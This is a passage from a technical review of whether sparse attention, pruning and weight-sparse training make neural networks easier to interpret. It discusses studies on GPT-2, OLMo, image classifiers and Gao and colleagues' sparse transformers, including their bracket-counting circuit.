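Many models use sparse attention only to save computation. Comparing every position with every other takes about n² steps for a text of n tokens, so doubling the length quadruples the work. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of methods that reduce this computation. Some restrict each position to a fixed pattern, such as a window of nearby tokens. The designers choose that pattern, so a zero outside the window is not evidence that the token was irrelevant. Others use a top-k rule, which keeps only the k highest attention scores for each position. The resulting pattern depends on the text, but every position gets the same number of connections, regardless of how many it needs.

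Attention made sparse to aid interpretation may even be slower than dense attention. Correia and colleagues' models ran at 75 per cent of the softmax model's speed when each head learned its α, and at 90 per cent with a fixed α of 1.5. Entmax is also used for purposes other than interpretability or speed. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025), for example, applies it to help models handle long texts. Describing a model as "sparse" therefore does not indicate that its attention is easy to interpret.

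### Removing attention from a trained language model

Draye and colleagues developed a method for making the attention of an existing language model sparse enough to read. They add a gate to every connection between two positions in every head. The gate G_ij is either 1 or 0, and the head multiplies its softmax weight by it:

probability that G_ij = 1: σ(q_i · k_j)

Here q_i and k_j are the vectors from which the head computes its attention score, and σ turns their product into a probability. Because the remaining weights do not have to add up to one, a head can pass on nothing at all, which is impossible with softmax or sparsemax. Further training then solves

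minimise the expected number of open gates, subject to loss ≤ target

Training minimises the number of open gates plus λ · (loss − target), adjusting λ as it goes. While the loss is below the target, λ falls and training favours closing gates. If the loss rises above the target, λ increases until the loss comes back down. Because λ adjusts this way, nobody has to choose the final degree of sparsity in advance.

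They applied this to GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and to OLMo-7B, with 7 billion. GPT-2 kept 0.22 per cent of its attention connections and OLMo kept 0.44 per cent. The target losses were 3.50 for GPT-2 and 2.29 for OLMo, compared with 3.48 and 2.25 for the original models, so the models became slightly worse. The sparse OLMo also largely kept its performance on standard benchmarks. These models therefore don't need most of their attention connections once they have been trained to work without them.

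To measure circuits, Draye and colleagues used pairs of prompts with different correct answers. They ranked heads by how much the answer changed when they replaced a head's activation with its value on the other prompt. They then kept just enough of the highest-ranked heads to account for 90 per cent of the model's preference for the correct answer. In a task that requires copying a letter, GPT-2 needed 61 heads before the extra training and 9 afterwards. Across all tasks, the circuits in the sparse models had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

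The reduction in heads is the more informative result. Both models had lost over 99.5 per cent of their connections, so any circuit in them was bound to contain far fewer. The ranking may also exaggerate the size of the original circuits, because heads that back each other up look unimportant one at a time, and the search may collect many unnecessary heads before it reaches 90 per cent. For each model, Draye and colleagues reported whichever of zero and mean ablation gave the smallest circuits. They also compared the sparse models with the originals and not with dense models that had received the same extra training, so sparsity may not account for the whole difference. (Whether such small circuits are faithful is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

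The smaller circuits describe the sparse GPT-2, which computes differently from the original. On two tasks, only about 40 to 50 per cent of its most important heads were also among the most important in the original. For individual connections, the overlap was 5 to 10 per cent, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues wanted training to reorganise the computation, so they do not regard this as a failure. But someone who wants to explain the original GPT-2 can't simply use the explanation of the sparse one. The method helps most when people are willing to use the sparse model itself.

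According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the benefit of this kind of training is that it makes attention patterns interpretable. Draye and colleagues counted heads and connections and interpreted some examples themselves, but they did not test whether sparse circuits help people predict the model's behaviour or find faults in it. The clearest practical benefit they measured was for researchers who trace how features influence each other. In GPT-2, sparse attention reduced by a factor of 3.4 the number of heads needed to account for 90 per cent of such an influence, and the time to analyse one prompt fell from several hours to several minutes.

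One example from Draye and colleagues shows both the benefit of sparse attention and its limit. After "The opposite of 'large' is", GPT-2 should predict "small". In the sparse model, five heads carried 80 per cent of the influence from the features for "large" to this answer, compared with more than forty in the original model. All five read from the position of "large" and wrote to the last position. Someone looking at a heat map of these heads would think that only the word "large" mattered. But when the researchers used feature analysis to trace why the heads attended there, they found that features for "opposite" had also contributed, because the position of "large" already carried information from the earlier word.

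## Does pruning a trained network make the rest easier to understand?

Draye and colleagues removed attention connections to make a model readable. Engineers have long removed weights from trained networks to save memory and computation, often with little change in accuracy. If a network can do without 90 per cent of its weights, those weights might be clutter that hides a simpler mechanism. Several groups have tested whether networks are easier to understand without them.

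### Magnitude pruning and lottery tickets

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. Suppose that training turns the five initial weights (0.2, 0.4, −0.1, −0.3, 0.5) into (0.8, −0.05, 0.3, −0.6, 0.1). Pruning the 40 per cent with the smallest magnitudes removes −0.05 and 0.1. The mask m = (1, 0, 1, 1, 0) has a 1 for each weight kept and a 0 for each weight removed. In ordinary pruning, training then continues from (0.8, 0, 0.3, −0.6, 0) so that the network can recover from the removal.

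Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, instead rewound the surviving weights to their initial values θ₀ and trained the sparse network from there:

m ⊙ θ₀ = (0.2, 0, −0.1, −0.3, 0)

They called the result a winning ticket if it matched the full network's accuracy after at most the same amount of training. They got the smallest tickets by repeating the cycle of training, pruning and rewinding. If each round removes 20 per cent of the remaining weights, 0.8ⁿ of the original weights are left after *n* rounds, or 51 per cent after three and 17 per cent after eight.

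In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, tickets matched the full network's accuracy until only about 3 per cent of the weights remained. When Frankle and Carbin kept the same mask but drew new random initial weights, accuracy began to fall with 21 per cent of the weights remaining, so the pattern of connections alone does not explain a ticket's success. In larger networks, the remaining weights usually have to be reset to the values they had shortly after training began. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) concludes that the lottery ticket hypothesis holds broadly, but that nobody has found a practical way to identify tickets before training.

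The lottery ticket hypothesis is about which sparse networks can learn a task, not whether people can understand a winning ticket better than the full network.

### The same number of recognisable units

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, considered three possibilities. Pruning might make a network more interpretable by removing clutter, make it less interpretable by squeezing several concepts into the same units, or make no difference. They applied the lottery-ticket procedure to ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and removed 20 per cent of the remaining weights in each round.

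To measure interpretability, they used network dissection, which compares a unit's activity with images in which people have labelled every pixel. A unit here is one convolutional filter, which looks for the same pattern all over the image. The method marks the places where the unit is most active and calculates

overlap = (pixels in both the marked area and the concept) / (pixels in either)

The unit counts as interpretable if this overlap exceeds 0.05 for some concept, such as a colour, a texture or an object. That threshold is low. If the unit marks 100 pixels and the concept covers 100, the unit passes even when they share only 10, because the overlap is 10 of the 190 pixels in either region, or 0.053.

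Frankle and Bau examined 2,048 units in each of three networks. The number of interpretable units stayed the same until about 17 per cent of the weights remained, then declined gradually. They judged the loss to be slight until less than 10 per cent remained. Accuracy changed in nearly the same way. They concluded that removing weights a network does not need for accuracy neither reduces nor improves its interpretability.

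This is reassuring for someone who has to use a pruned network, but it doesn't help anyone understand one. Magnitude pruning removes connections and leaves nearly all the units in place, so there are about as many units to explain as before, and the same share match a concept. If the surplus weights had been obscuring the units' roles, more units should have matched a concept after pruning.

Network dissection measures what a unit responds to, not how it computes its response, so it does not test whether pruning makes that computation easier to trace. Having fewer connections might help, but a unit with 2,048 inputs would still have about 205 after 90 per cent pruning.

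Pruning can also make existing explanations out of date. After 89 per cent of the weights were removed, nearly 80 per cent of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70 per cent of those still responded to the same concept. Only about 56 per cent of the labels given to those units in the original network would therefore still be correct. Some of this change may come from retraining, since each round of pruning restarts training from an early point.

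*Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (von Rad and Seuffert, 2024) reports a similar result for another image classifier, GoogLeNet, using a different measure, the Mechanistic Interpretability Score. This score estimates how easily an observer could tell which new images activate a unit strongly and which weakly, after seeing examples of both. A program judges the similarity of the images, so the test needs no people. Across three pruning methods, the correlation between this score and the share of weights removed was 0.092, which was not significant.

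Their experiment also casts doubt on the measure. Some heavily pruned networks that had not been retrained scored well on it even though they were right only 0.1 per cent of the time, no better than random guessing among 1,000 classes. Von Rad and Seuffert point out that a network could have units that clearly separate colours and still classify almost nothing correctly. Heap and colleagues found a similar weakness in the scores for sparse autoencoders.

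### What people make of the heat maps

Only one of these pruning experiments tested this with people on a large scale. In *Less Is More*, Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2023) pruned VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, and collected 37,500 answers on Mechanical Turk. They explained its predictions with Grad-CAM, which colours each region of an image by how much the last convolutional layer's activity there supports the predicted class.

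In a preliminary experiment, participants saw a photograph with two heat maps, one from the original network and one from a pruned network, and chose the algorithm that seemed more reasonable. When the pruned network had half the original weights, participants judged the two equally reasonable in 39 per cent of answers. Of the remaining answers, 53.4 per cent favoured the pruned network. When the pruned network had only one thirty-second of the weights, 52.9 per cent of answers favoured the original, again excluding ties.

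The participants rarely agreed. Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.13 for these heat maps and 0.09 in a larger experiment that compared four degrees of pruning. In another test, participants saw only the tenth of each image that Grad-CAM rated most important and had to name the object. They were right most often with the network that had been pruned to half its weights, which also classified images slightly more accurately than the original.

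Merkle and colleagues conclude that mild pruning improves explainability and heavy pruning harms it. The benefit is small and applies to how plausible the explanations seem, not how faithful they are to the network's computation. The pruned networks had received additional training, so the benefit may not come from removing weights.

Automated measures of heat maps have not answered this question. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, measured how much of each heat map fell inside the outline of the object. In two convolutional networks, both this measure and accuracy improved slightly after pruning removed 15 or 26 per cent of the weights. One vision transformer showed no such improvement at any level of pruning, and another showed only a partial one. Cassano and colleagues conclude that pruning generally makes interpretability worse.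 Using their measure means assuming that a network should rely on the object itself. If a network recognises fish by the water around them, a heat map that correctly shows this would get a low score.

Demetriou, Sananikone and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on the Faithfulness of Feature Attribution Explanations*, tested faithfulness instead, by covering the regions that a heat map ranked highest and recording how much the output changed. Their networks labelled objects and estimated distances or surface orientation in pictures of rooms and streets. Again, pruning did little harm and brought no clear gain. Removing individual weights hardly affected faithfulness until about 90 per cent were gone, while removing whole channels lowered it sooner.

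### Concepts that drift or merge

Heat maps show which parts of an image a network uses, but not which features it detects there. Ghosh and Batmanghelich (2023), in *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods*, therefore trained a simple classifier on top of each pruned network to identify a bird or a skin lesion from named concepts. The concepts with the largest weights changed during pruning. For a malignant lesion, the original network's top three were all clinically relevant. With 23 per cent of the network's weights left, the top three included "typical pigment network", which had been the leading sign of a benign lesion. For the white pelican, the top three at one stage were a yellow belly, yellow underparts and yellow as the main colour.

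These networks' accuracy on birds also fell, from 84.8 per cent to 48 per cent by the time 28 per cent of the weights remained, so they were no longer winning tickets. A network that misidentifies about half the birds is likely to use the wrong concepts, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of sparsity from the effect of lost accuracy.

Suwal, Clifford and colleagues largely avoided this problem in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025). Their ResNet-18 distinguished ten classes with 84.2 per cent accuracy before pruning and 84.0 per cent after losing 70 per cent of its weights. They extracted groups of image patches that activate the network in similar ways and examined those for the class "parachute" by eye. In the original network, the most important groups showed bright canopies against the sky. This was still largely true after 10 or 20 per cent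 of the weights were removed. From 30 per cent onwards, the groups increasingly mixed parachutes with unrelated textures and water, and at 70 per cent only the most important group still clearly showed parachutes.

One class inspected by eye is weak evidence, but it fits the possibility that a network with fewer connections has to combine concepts it used to represent separately. It also conflicts with the heat maps from the same networks. Suwal and colleagues tested two types of heat map, and one of them, integrated gradients, scored highest for faithfulness with 50 to 70 per cent of the weights removed, when the concepts were least coherent. They measured faithfulness by how quickly accuracy fell when they removed the pixels that the heat map ranked highest. But accuracy may also fall quickly because the pruned network performs poorly when any pixels are missing.

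### Comparing with a dense network that had the same training

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) checked for both problems, the additional training and the fragility. Zhang pruned DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies images, mostly with a method called Wanda, which ranks each weight by its size multiplied by the typical size of its input. Zhang then trained the pruned network further to recover its accuracy, and gave an unpruned copy the same further training.

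| Measure | Original | Dense, trained further | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well the weights divide into separate groups | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| How well a neuron separates one class from the rest (0.5 is chance) | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| Size of the circuit for one class, as a share of all nodes | 15.0% | – | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Accuracy kept when a random 10% of nodes are ablated | 76% | 74% | 50% | 2% |

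The neurons of the 70 per cent pruned network separate classes less well than those of the original, but slightly better than those of the dense copy, which was trained further without pruning. Without the dense copy, the decline from the original could be mistaken for an effect of pruning. None of the experiments with heat maps compared a pruned network with a dense copy.

To find the circuit for a class such as "American alligator", Zhang looked for a small set of nodes that reproduces the network's decisions about that class when every other node is fixed at its mean activation (mean ablation). The search follows the method Gao and colleagues used for language models. A circuit can look smaller just because it reproduces its network's decisions less accurately, so Zhang trimmed the circuits until each matched its own network equally well.

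The circuits of the pruned networks had about three and nine times fewer weights than those of the original, but removing 70 per cent of the weights everywhere would make any set of connections about 3.3 times smaller. The pruned circuits had slightly more nodes, which are what a reader has to interpret. The original needed about 11,100 of its 74,160 nodes for one class, and the pruned networks needed about 420 to 620 more. In a separate comparison, some of the increase came from further training and the rest from pruning. It is more certain that the number of nodes did not fall than that it rose, because with a different replacement value for the ablated nodes, one of the 90 per cent pruned networks no longer differed clearly from the original.

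The circuits contain the weights that a class depends on. Zhang pruned 70 per cent of the weights without any further training, which lowered accuracy on alligators from 92 to 48 per cent. Putting back only the weights inside the alligator circuit restored accuracy to 92 per cent. Over all 100 classes, this repair undid 93 per cent of the damage, while putting back the same number of weights from outside the circuits undid at most 42 per cent. Circuit size is therefore a reasonable measure of how complicated a decision is, and pruning did not make the circuits smaller.

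The last row of the table confirms the fragility. The pruned networks lost confidence faster than the original both when the pixels ranked highest by a heat map were deleted first and when pixels were deleted in random order. Researchers normally count a faster drop in the first case as a sign of a better heat map, but the heat maps' advantage over a random order shrank from 0.18 in the original to 0.14 with 70 per cent of the weights gone and 0.01 with 90 per cent gone. Suwal and colleagues did not compare with a random order, so their gains in faithfulness may also be due to fragility, though that would not explain why their heat maps became more concentrated.

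### Which attention heads survive

Researchers have often pruned text models by removing whole attention heads, which reduces the number of parts. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, gave each head of a translation model a gate and trained the model with a penalty on the number of open gates. They removed 38 of the 48 heads in the part of an English–Russian model that reads the source sentence. Translation quality fell by only 0.15 points on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures similarity to human translations. The most important heads had consistent roles, often ones a linguist would recognise, and pruning removed the specialised heads last.

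This result favours pruning, since ten heads are far easier to study than 48, and these ten include the ones that people can describe. Pruning helped by showing which heads were worth studying, but it did not give them their roles. It may not help in this way with other models. Baan and colleagues found that their summarisation models switched off most of the specialised heads.

*When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) found no such connection in BERT. The researchers sorted attention heads by the visual pattern of their attention weights. Heads that attend mainly to neighbouring words produce a diagonal line, and heads that attend mainly to special tokens, such as the one that marks the end of a sentence, produce vertical lines. Others have irregular patterns, which could reflect grammatical relations between words. Having an irregular pattern had practically no correlation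 with being among the heads that most consistently survived pruning (0.015, or 0.025 when the weights were adjusted for the length of the vectors they apply to).

These correlations show that pruning did not favour heads that might encode grammar, but the surviving heads may still be easy to describe. Many important heads had diagonal patterns, which have very simple descriptions, such as "attends to the next word". Several of these heads seem redundant, so the survivors are not a minimal set with one function each. An attention pattern is also weak evidence of what a head contributes, as the dispute over heat maps showed.

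In an idealised model, pruning can leave roughly one attention head per feature. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) trained attention heads on artificial data with a known number of hidden features. With H heads and F features, about H − F heads could be removed without much loss. The result depends on data built from separate features, and nobody knows how many features a language model has or whether they are similarly separate.

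### When pruning uncovers local connections

The best evidence that pruning can reveal readable structure comes from a very simple image classifier. In a fully connected network, each neuron in the first layer receives every pixel, and the design doesn't indicate which pixels are adjacent. Convolutional networks work better on images because their designers restrict each neuron to a small patch. Pellegrini and Biroli (2021), in *Sifting out the features by pruning*, asked whether pruning a fully connected network would produce the same restriction.

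Pellegrini and Biroli trained a fully connected network on 1.3 million images of 32 by 32 pixels. In each round of pruning, they removed 30 per cent of the remaining weights and reset the rest to their values from early in training. Accuracy rose from less than 9 per cent to more than 12 per cent once 99 per cent of the weights were gone; guessing would be right 0.1 per cent of the time. By then, a first-layer neuron had on average 31 of its original 3,072 inputs, but a few neurons had kept far more. The inputs of these neurons formed compact patches or short lines, often horizontal or vertical, much like the edge detectors of a convolutional network. When Pellegrini and Biroli removed the best-connected neurons, accuracy fell much faster than when they removed the others.

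Someone looking at such a neuron can see that it responds to, say, a vertical edge on the left of the image, and the ablation indicates that neurons of this kind matter. This makes the network easier to understand, but the same experiments show that little of this gain comes from sparsity alone. When Pellegrini and Biroli used only a small fraction of the images, an equally sparse network had connections that looked random. The same happened when they regrouped the 1,000 categories into ten arbitrary classes of unrelated objects. With ten meaningful classes, such as dogs or devices, the connections were local again.

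In *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024) added a comparison with random pruning, which left connections that were much less local at the same sparsity. Pruning all at once produced a blurrier version of the pattern than pruning in rounds. They also trained networks on artificial copies of the images that preserved each pixel's average and the correlations between pairs of pixels but contained no sharp edges. Magnitude pruning then left diffuse connections with no obvious structure.

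Redman and colleagues traced the effect to the weighted sum that each neuron computes. Sharp edges in images make these sums non-Gaussian, which roughly means that most are small and a few are very large. Magnitude pruning removed the weights whose absence made the sums more non-Gaussian, and each round of retraining started from a network whose sums were already further from Gaussian. Olshausen and Field's patterns also depended on non-Gaussian statistics, although their method made the coefficients sparse rather than the connections.

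The networks in these experiments had the same proportion of zero weights whether or not their connections were readable. They differed in whether the data contained local structure, whether the task required the network to learn it, and whether the pruning rule preserved it. The result is easiest to see in the first layer, where the inputs are pixels that can be displayed as a picture. Connections into the second layer were only fairly local, and neurons with an average number of connections had no clear shape.

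### Why the largest weights need not be the readable ones

A pruning rule designed to preserve accuracy has no reason to prefer readable parts. Suppose a neuron computes

0.9 · cat + 0.8 · car + 0.1 · dog

Magnitude pruning removes the connection to "dog" first and leaves a neuron that still responds to both cats and cars. Making the neuron monosemantic would require removing the connection to "car", which is nearly the largest and probably matters to the network's accuracy. Similarly, in a calculation Bricken and colleagues made for a single neuron, the polysemantic solution had the lower loss, so a pruning rule that protects performance would keep it.

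Retraining doesn't correct this, because it adjusts the remaining weights to lower the loss. If fewer connections have to carry the same information, the loss may be lowest when concepts share them. In the image networks with local connections, the same weights happened to make the network both accurate and readable, since connections to neighbouring pixels are useful for classifying photographs and easy for people to recognise.

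Zhang suggests that the way the weights were pruned is a further reason. Both pruning rules in that study ignore classes when ranking weights, so they don't gather the computation for one class in one place. They also remove weights after the dense network has already organised its computation. Training with few weights from the start could lead a network to organise its computation differently, and Gao and colleagues found smaller circuits in language models trained that way. Zhang has not yet tested this idea by training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from scratch.

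## Does training with few connections give circuits that people can read?

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI limited the number of connections in their transformers during training. They reasoned that if each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels (their term for entries of the residual stream), the network has less opportunity to spread one concept over many channels or to use more neurons for it than necessary.

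### Training with a shrinking budget of weights

The program keeps only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step. At first it can keep them all, but the limit falls steadily over the first half of training. For a matrix of a million weights with a final limit of 1,000, the program would keep about 500,000 after a quarter of the training and 1,000 from the halfway point onwards. Unlike a weight removed in the lottery-ticket procedure, a weight set to zero here can return, because the optimiser still computes an update for it. If that update is large enough, the weight displaces another.

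Most of the models had eight layers and 2,048 channels, and in the sparsest about 1 weight in 1,000 was non-zero. Gao and colleagues trained them on Python code written by other language models. Part of this code was simple and repetitive because the researchers hoped that interesting circuits would then appear in small models.

### Isolating the circuit for one task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of code. In one, it closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark, depending on how the string began. In another, it has to keep track of whether a variable holds a set or a string. Other tasks depend on whether a loop began with "for" or "while", or on how many brackets need closing.

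For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that still performs it. The nodes of a circuit are single neurons, single channels inside an attention head, and the points at which a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. The edges are the non-zero weights between nodes. For example, one neuron that reads from one channel and writes to another makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges. These nodes are much finer than the whole attention heads used as nodes in many earlier circuits.

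The search gives every node a trainable number τ_i and multiplies the node's activation by a gate, which is 1 if τ_i is positive and 0 otherwise. It then minimises

(loss on the task) + c · (number of open gates)

where c sets the price of keeping a node. A gate that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so training substitutes the slope of a smooth curve. The search mean-ablates closed nodes, using averages over the training text. The final circuit has just enough nodes to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right continuation.

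At equal pretraining loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense one, measured by the number of edges and averaged over the tasks. The ratio was similar whether the circuits had to perform the task roughly or almost perfectly. Ablating only the nodes in a circuit and leaving everything else in place severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. (Whether they also show how the intact model computes its answer is the subject of the next section.)

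### How the model closes a string

Small circuits may still be unreadable, so Gao and colleagues interpreted three of them by hand, spending about one researcher-day on each. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Suppose that the code so far is

print("hello

and the model has to close the string. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening mark, one to double quotes and the other to single quotes. They write to two residual channels. The first channel is positive for both kinds of mark, so it records that a string began here. The second is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records which kind.

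A later attention head uses the first channel to attend to the opening mark rather than to "hello", and it copies information from the second channel to the last position. A positive value there favours a closing double quote, and a negative value favours a single one.

Gao and colleagues checked parts of this account outside the task. They describe the head's query, the signal at the last position that the head compares with earlier positions, as constant. Replacing the query with a constant throughout the training text raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 for removing it altogether, so the description is a good approximation but not exact. Across the training text, the node that carries the result to the last position was also consistently positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They chose this node as a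 clear example, and not every node was so consistent.

The search started from a known task, so the researchers knew what to look for. Someone reading the model without a task in mind would have to consider every connection of a node, including those irrelevant to closing strings. Gao and colleagues therefore counted all of a node's connections.

| Task | Parts in the explanation | Connections between these parts and the rest of the model |
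|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 4 | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 | 100 |
| Counting brackets | 6 | 283 |

The count for the bracket circuit leaves out 59 attention channels and neurons, with another 1,217 connections, that the researchers omitted from their explanation. They only partly explain the circuit for the variable's type. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value, and a second head later uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. The researchers are optimistic that someone could find the string circuit without starting from a task, but think that the other two would be difficult to find this way.

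### Predicting when the model will fail

In the bracket task, the model has to end a flat list with one closing bracket and a nested list with two. The obvious method is to add one to a count at every opening bracket and subtract one at every closing bracket. The circuit that Gao and colleagues found does something cruder. An attention head spreads its attention evenly over the preceding text, and the value it copies is large only at opening brackets. Its output is therefore roughly

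depth signal ∝ (number of opening brackets) / (number of tokens so far)

A second head acts as a threshold. If the signal is strong enough, the model predicts two closing brackets, and otherwise one.

Because the model averages over tokens instead of counting brackets, the length of the text can make it close the wrong number. Suppose it closes two brackets when the average is above 0.15 and one when it is below. Ten tokens with two opening brackets give 0.2, and ten tokens with one give 0.1, so the model gets both right. But if the inner list is long and the text reaches 40 tokens, two opening brackets give only 0.05, and the model should wrongly close just one. A stray opening bracket in an earlier comment should cause the opposite mistake. With two opening brackets in 12 tokens, the average would be 0.17, and the model should close two brackets for a flat list that needs one.

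Gao and colleagues tested both predictions on the whole, unpruned model, and it made both predicted mistakes. As lists grew longer, the activation of the channel that carries the depth signal fell, and so did the model's probability of closing a nested list correctly. Dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists.

These predictions are better evidence of understanding than the circuit diagram. The researchers drew the diagram to fit prompts on which they already knew the model's answers, and another mechanism might have fitted those prompts equally well. The predictions were about new inputs and could have been wrong. People can often pass simulability tests just by knowing the right answer, but that would not have been enough here because the researchers were predicting errors. The whole model made these errors, so the search for a small circuit cannot have created them.

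The evidence is weaker for the dense models. A dense model's failure on long lists does not show that it also averages over brackets, because many mechanisms become less reliable as a text gets longer. Gao and colleagues did not trace the corresponding channel in the dense models. The same researchers also built the sparse models, found the circuit and made the predictions. No one has tested whether other people could do the same with these circuits, or whether they would do better than with a dense model.

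### How much of the gain comes from sparse weights?

The comparison at equal pretraining loss controls for capability but not for width. Gao and colleagues also trained models with 0.9 million to 14.8 million non-zero weights and varied the size of the network separately. Among models of the same total size, those with fewer non-zero weights had smaller circuits and a higher loss. Making the network wider with the same number of non-zero weights made the circuits smaller and lowered the loss.

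Fewer non-zero weights therefore give smaller circuits even without extra width, but they also reduce capability. Extra width recovers the capability while leaving each neuron with fewer connections. A wider network also has more possible places for the same number of connections, so training can find a better arrangement. The 16-fold difference is best understood as the result of sparse weights in a wide network. Neither comparison shows how much a dense network would gain from the same width.

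Activation sparsity also contributed. At each node location, the models kept only the largest quarter of the activations and set the rest to zero. When Gao and colleagues varied this fraction while keeping the weights and network size the same, some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between capability and circuit size, but too much made it worse. The models with different numbers of non-zero weights had the same activation limit, so that limit cannot explain why their circuits differed, but the main result still comes from both kinds of sparsity.

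The two are hard to separate completely, because sparse weights also changed the activations. Activity in the residual stream became more concentrated in rare, large values as Gao and colleagues removed weights. They also found that with sparse weights, more neurons could be active at once before their meanings became mixed. (A later section asks what activation sparsity does in networks with dense weights.)

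Several other design choices favoured readable circuits. The attention heads were unusually small, which seemed to give each head a clearer role. A separate dense table supplied the probability of each token given only the one before it, so the sparse part of the network did not have to store these probabilities. The training text included simple code, and Gao and colleagues did not test how much this mattered. Models that share these choices can still be compared with each other, but the diagrams are only a limited guide to what sparse weights alone would produce.

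Another problem is that the search minimises the number of nodes, but the reported size is the number of edges, a measure that favours networks with few edges by construction. Circuits can have far fewer edges but no fewer nodes, as in Zhang's pruned image classifiers.

Circuits with fewer edges are easier for a reader to follow, but an edge count cannot show whether the sparse model also uses fewer nodes. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) counted nodes in a replication on short stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two language tasks, but on a third task only two of the sparse models did, and the reduction was smaller. Training with few weights therefore seems able to reduce the number of nodes too, though less reliably than the 16-fold figure suggests.

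Another measurement by Gao and colleagues, however, suggests that sparser weights can make individual nodes harder to explain. A node is simplest to explain if all that matters is whether it is on or off. They tested whether this was enough by restricting each node in a circuit to two levels and measuring how much performance on the task fell. The results were noisy, but at a fixed network size, models with more non-zero weights generally lost less performance. Sparser weights gave smaller circuits, but the nodes in them depended more on exact strengths. In the bracket circuit, for instance, the depth channel has a different strength outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one, so an explanation of the mechanism has to include that strength.

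### Describing one weight at a time

Gao and colleagues explained a few circuits for tasks they had chosen, so their work leaves open whether the rest of a sparse network is readable. In *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled individual non-zero weights and asked whether a short description could specify when each one matters across a large body of text.

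They first set one weight to zero and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. A language model examined these places and proposed 100 rules for that weight, written as small Python functions, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". The rules could use the current token and up to eight tokens on either side. The best rule for each weight was then tested.

The test switches the weight off everywhere except where the rule applies. Let L be the loss of the intact model, L_off the loss with the weight always off, and L_rule the loss with the weight on only where the rule applies. Then

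recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L) / (L_off − L)

A recovery of 1 means the weight matters only where the rule applies. The inverse score uses the same formula but keeps the weight on only where the rule does *not* apply, and it should be close to 0. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.000 and removing a weight raises it to 2.010. If keeping the weight on only for digits gives 2.001, the recovery is 0.9. If keeping it on everywhere except for digits gives 2.009, the inverse is 0.1. A weight counted as interpretable if its recovery was at least 0.75, its inverse was at most 0.25, and the rule applied to no more than half of all tokens.

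This test is causal, unlike the usual automated interpretability scores. It also has a sensible baseline, since a rule that picks 40 per cent of tokens at random would recover about 40 per cent of the effect and leave an inverse of about 0.6, so it would fail.

With 100 attempts per weight, however, the best rule might fit chance patterns in the text used to propose it. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore scored the rules again on text that the language model had not seen, and then on ten separate samples of such text. The robust rate counts only weights whose rules pass on new text and score reliably high across the samples.

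| Model | Weights | Training text | Robustly interpretable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' model | Sparse | Python code | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | Sparse | Short stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | Dense | Short stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | Dense | Mixed text | 0.4% |

The most informative comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and were trained on the same text. The share of interpretable weights is about six times as large in the sparse model as in the other. Gao and colleagues' model has the highest share, but it was trained on code, where keywords and punctuation make simple rules more likely to succeed.

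Other published figures from this work are higher. The conference abstract of *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* reports 17 to 35 per cent for the sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for the dense ones. Those rates correspond to a looser test, which requires a single pass on new text but not that the score hold up across samples. Another summary gives 12 to 31 per cent for the sparse models, which lies between the looser and stricter results. The stricter test lowers the sparse models' rates by about half but removes most of the dense models' successes. Stable differences between weights accounted for 85 to 90 per cent of the variation in their scores in the sparse models, but less than half in Pythia.

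The absolute rates also depend on which language model writes the rules. In a version of the test with fewer attempts, they varied by as much as 30 percentage points. The order of the four models never changed, so the contrast between sparse and dense is much better supported than any one percentage.

On the robust measure, at least 85 per cent of the non-zero weights in the sparse models still have no adequate description. Some of them may have clear roles that a rule about nearby tokens cannot express, such as responding to any mention of a person. The range of tokens a rule can use also matters. No rule about the current token alone could describe one weight in the string circuit, because the same quotation mark may open or close a string, but a rule that looked back up to eight tokens scored 0.83. Many other weights have such small effects that noise may hide their function. Counting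 the zero weights as explained would greatly raise the proportion of explained parameters, but only by including connections the network does not have.

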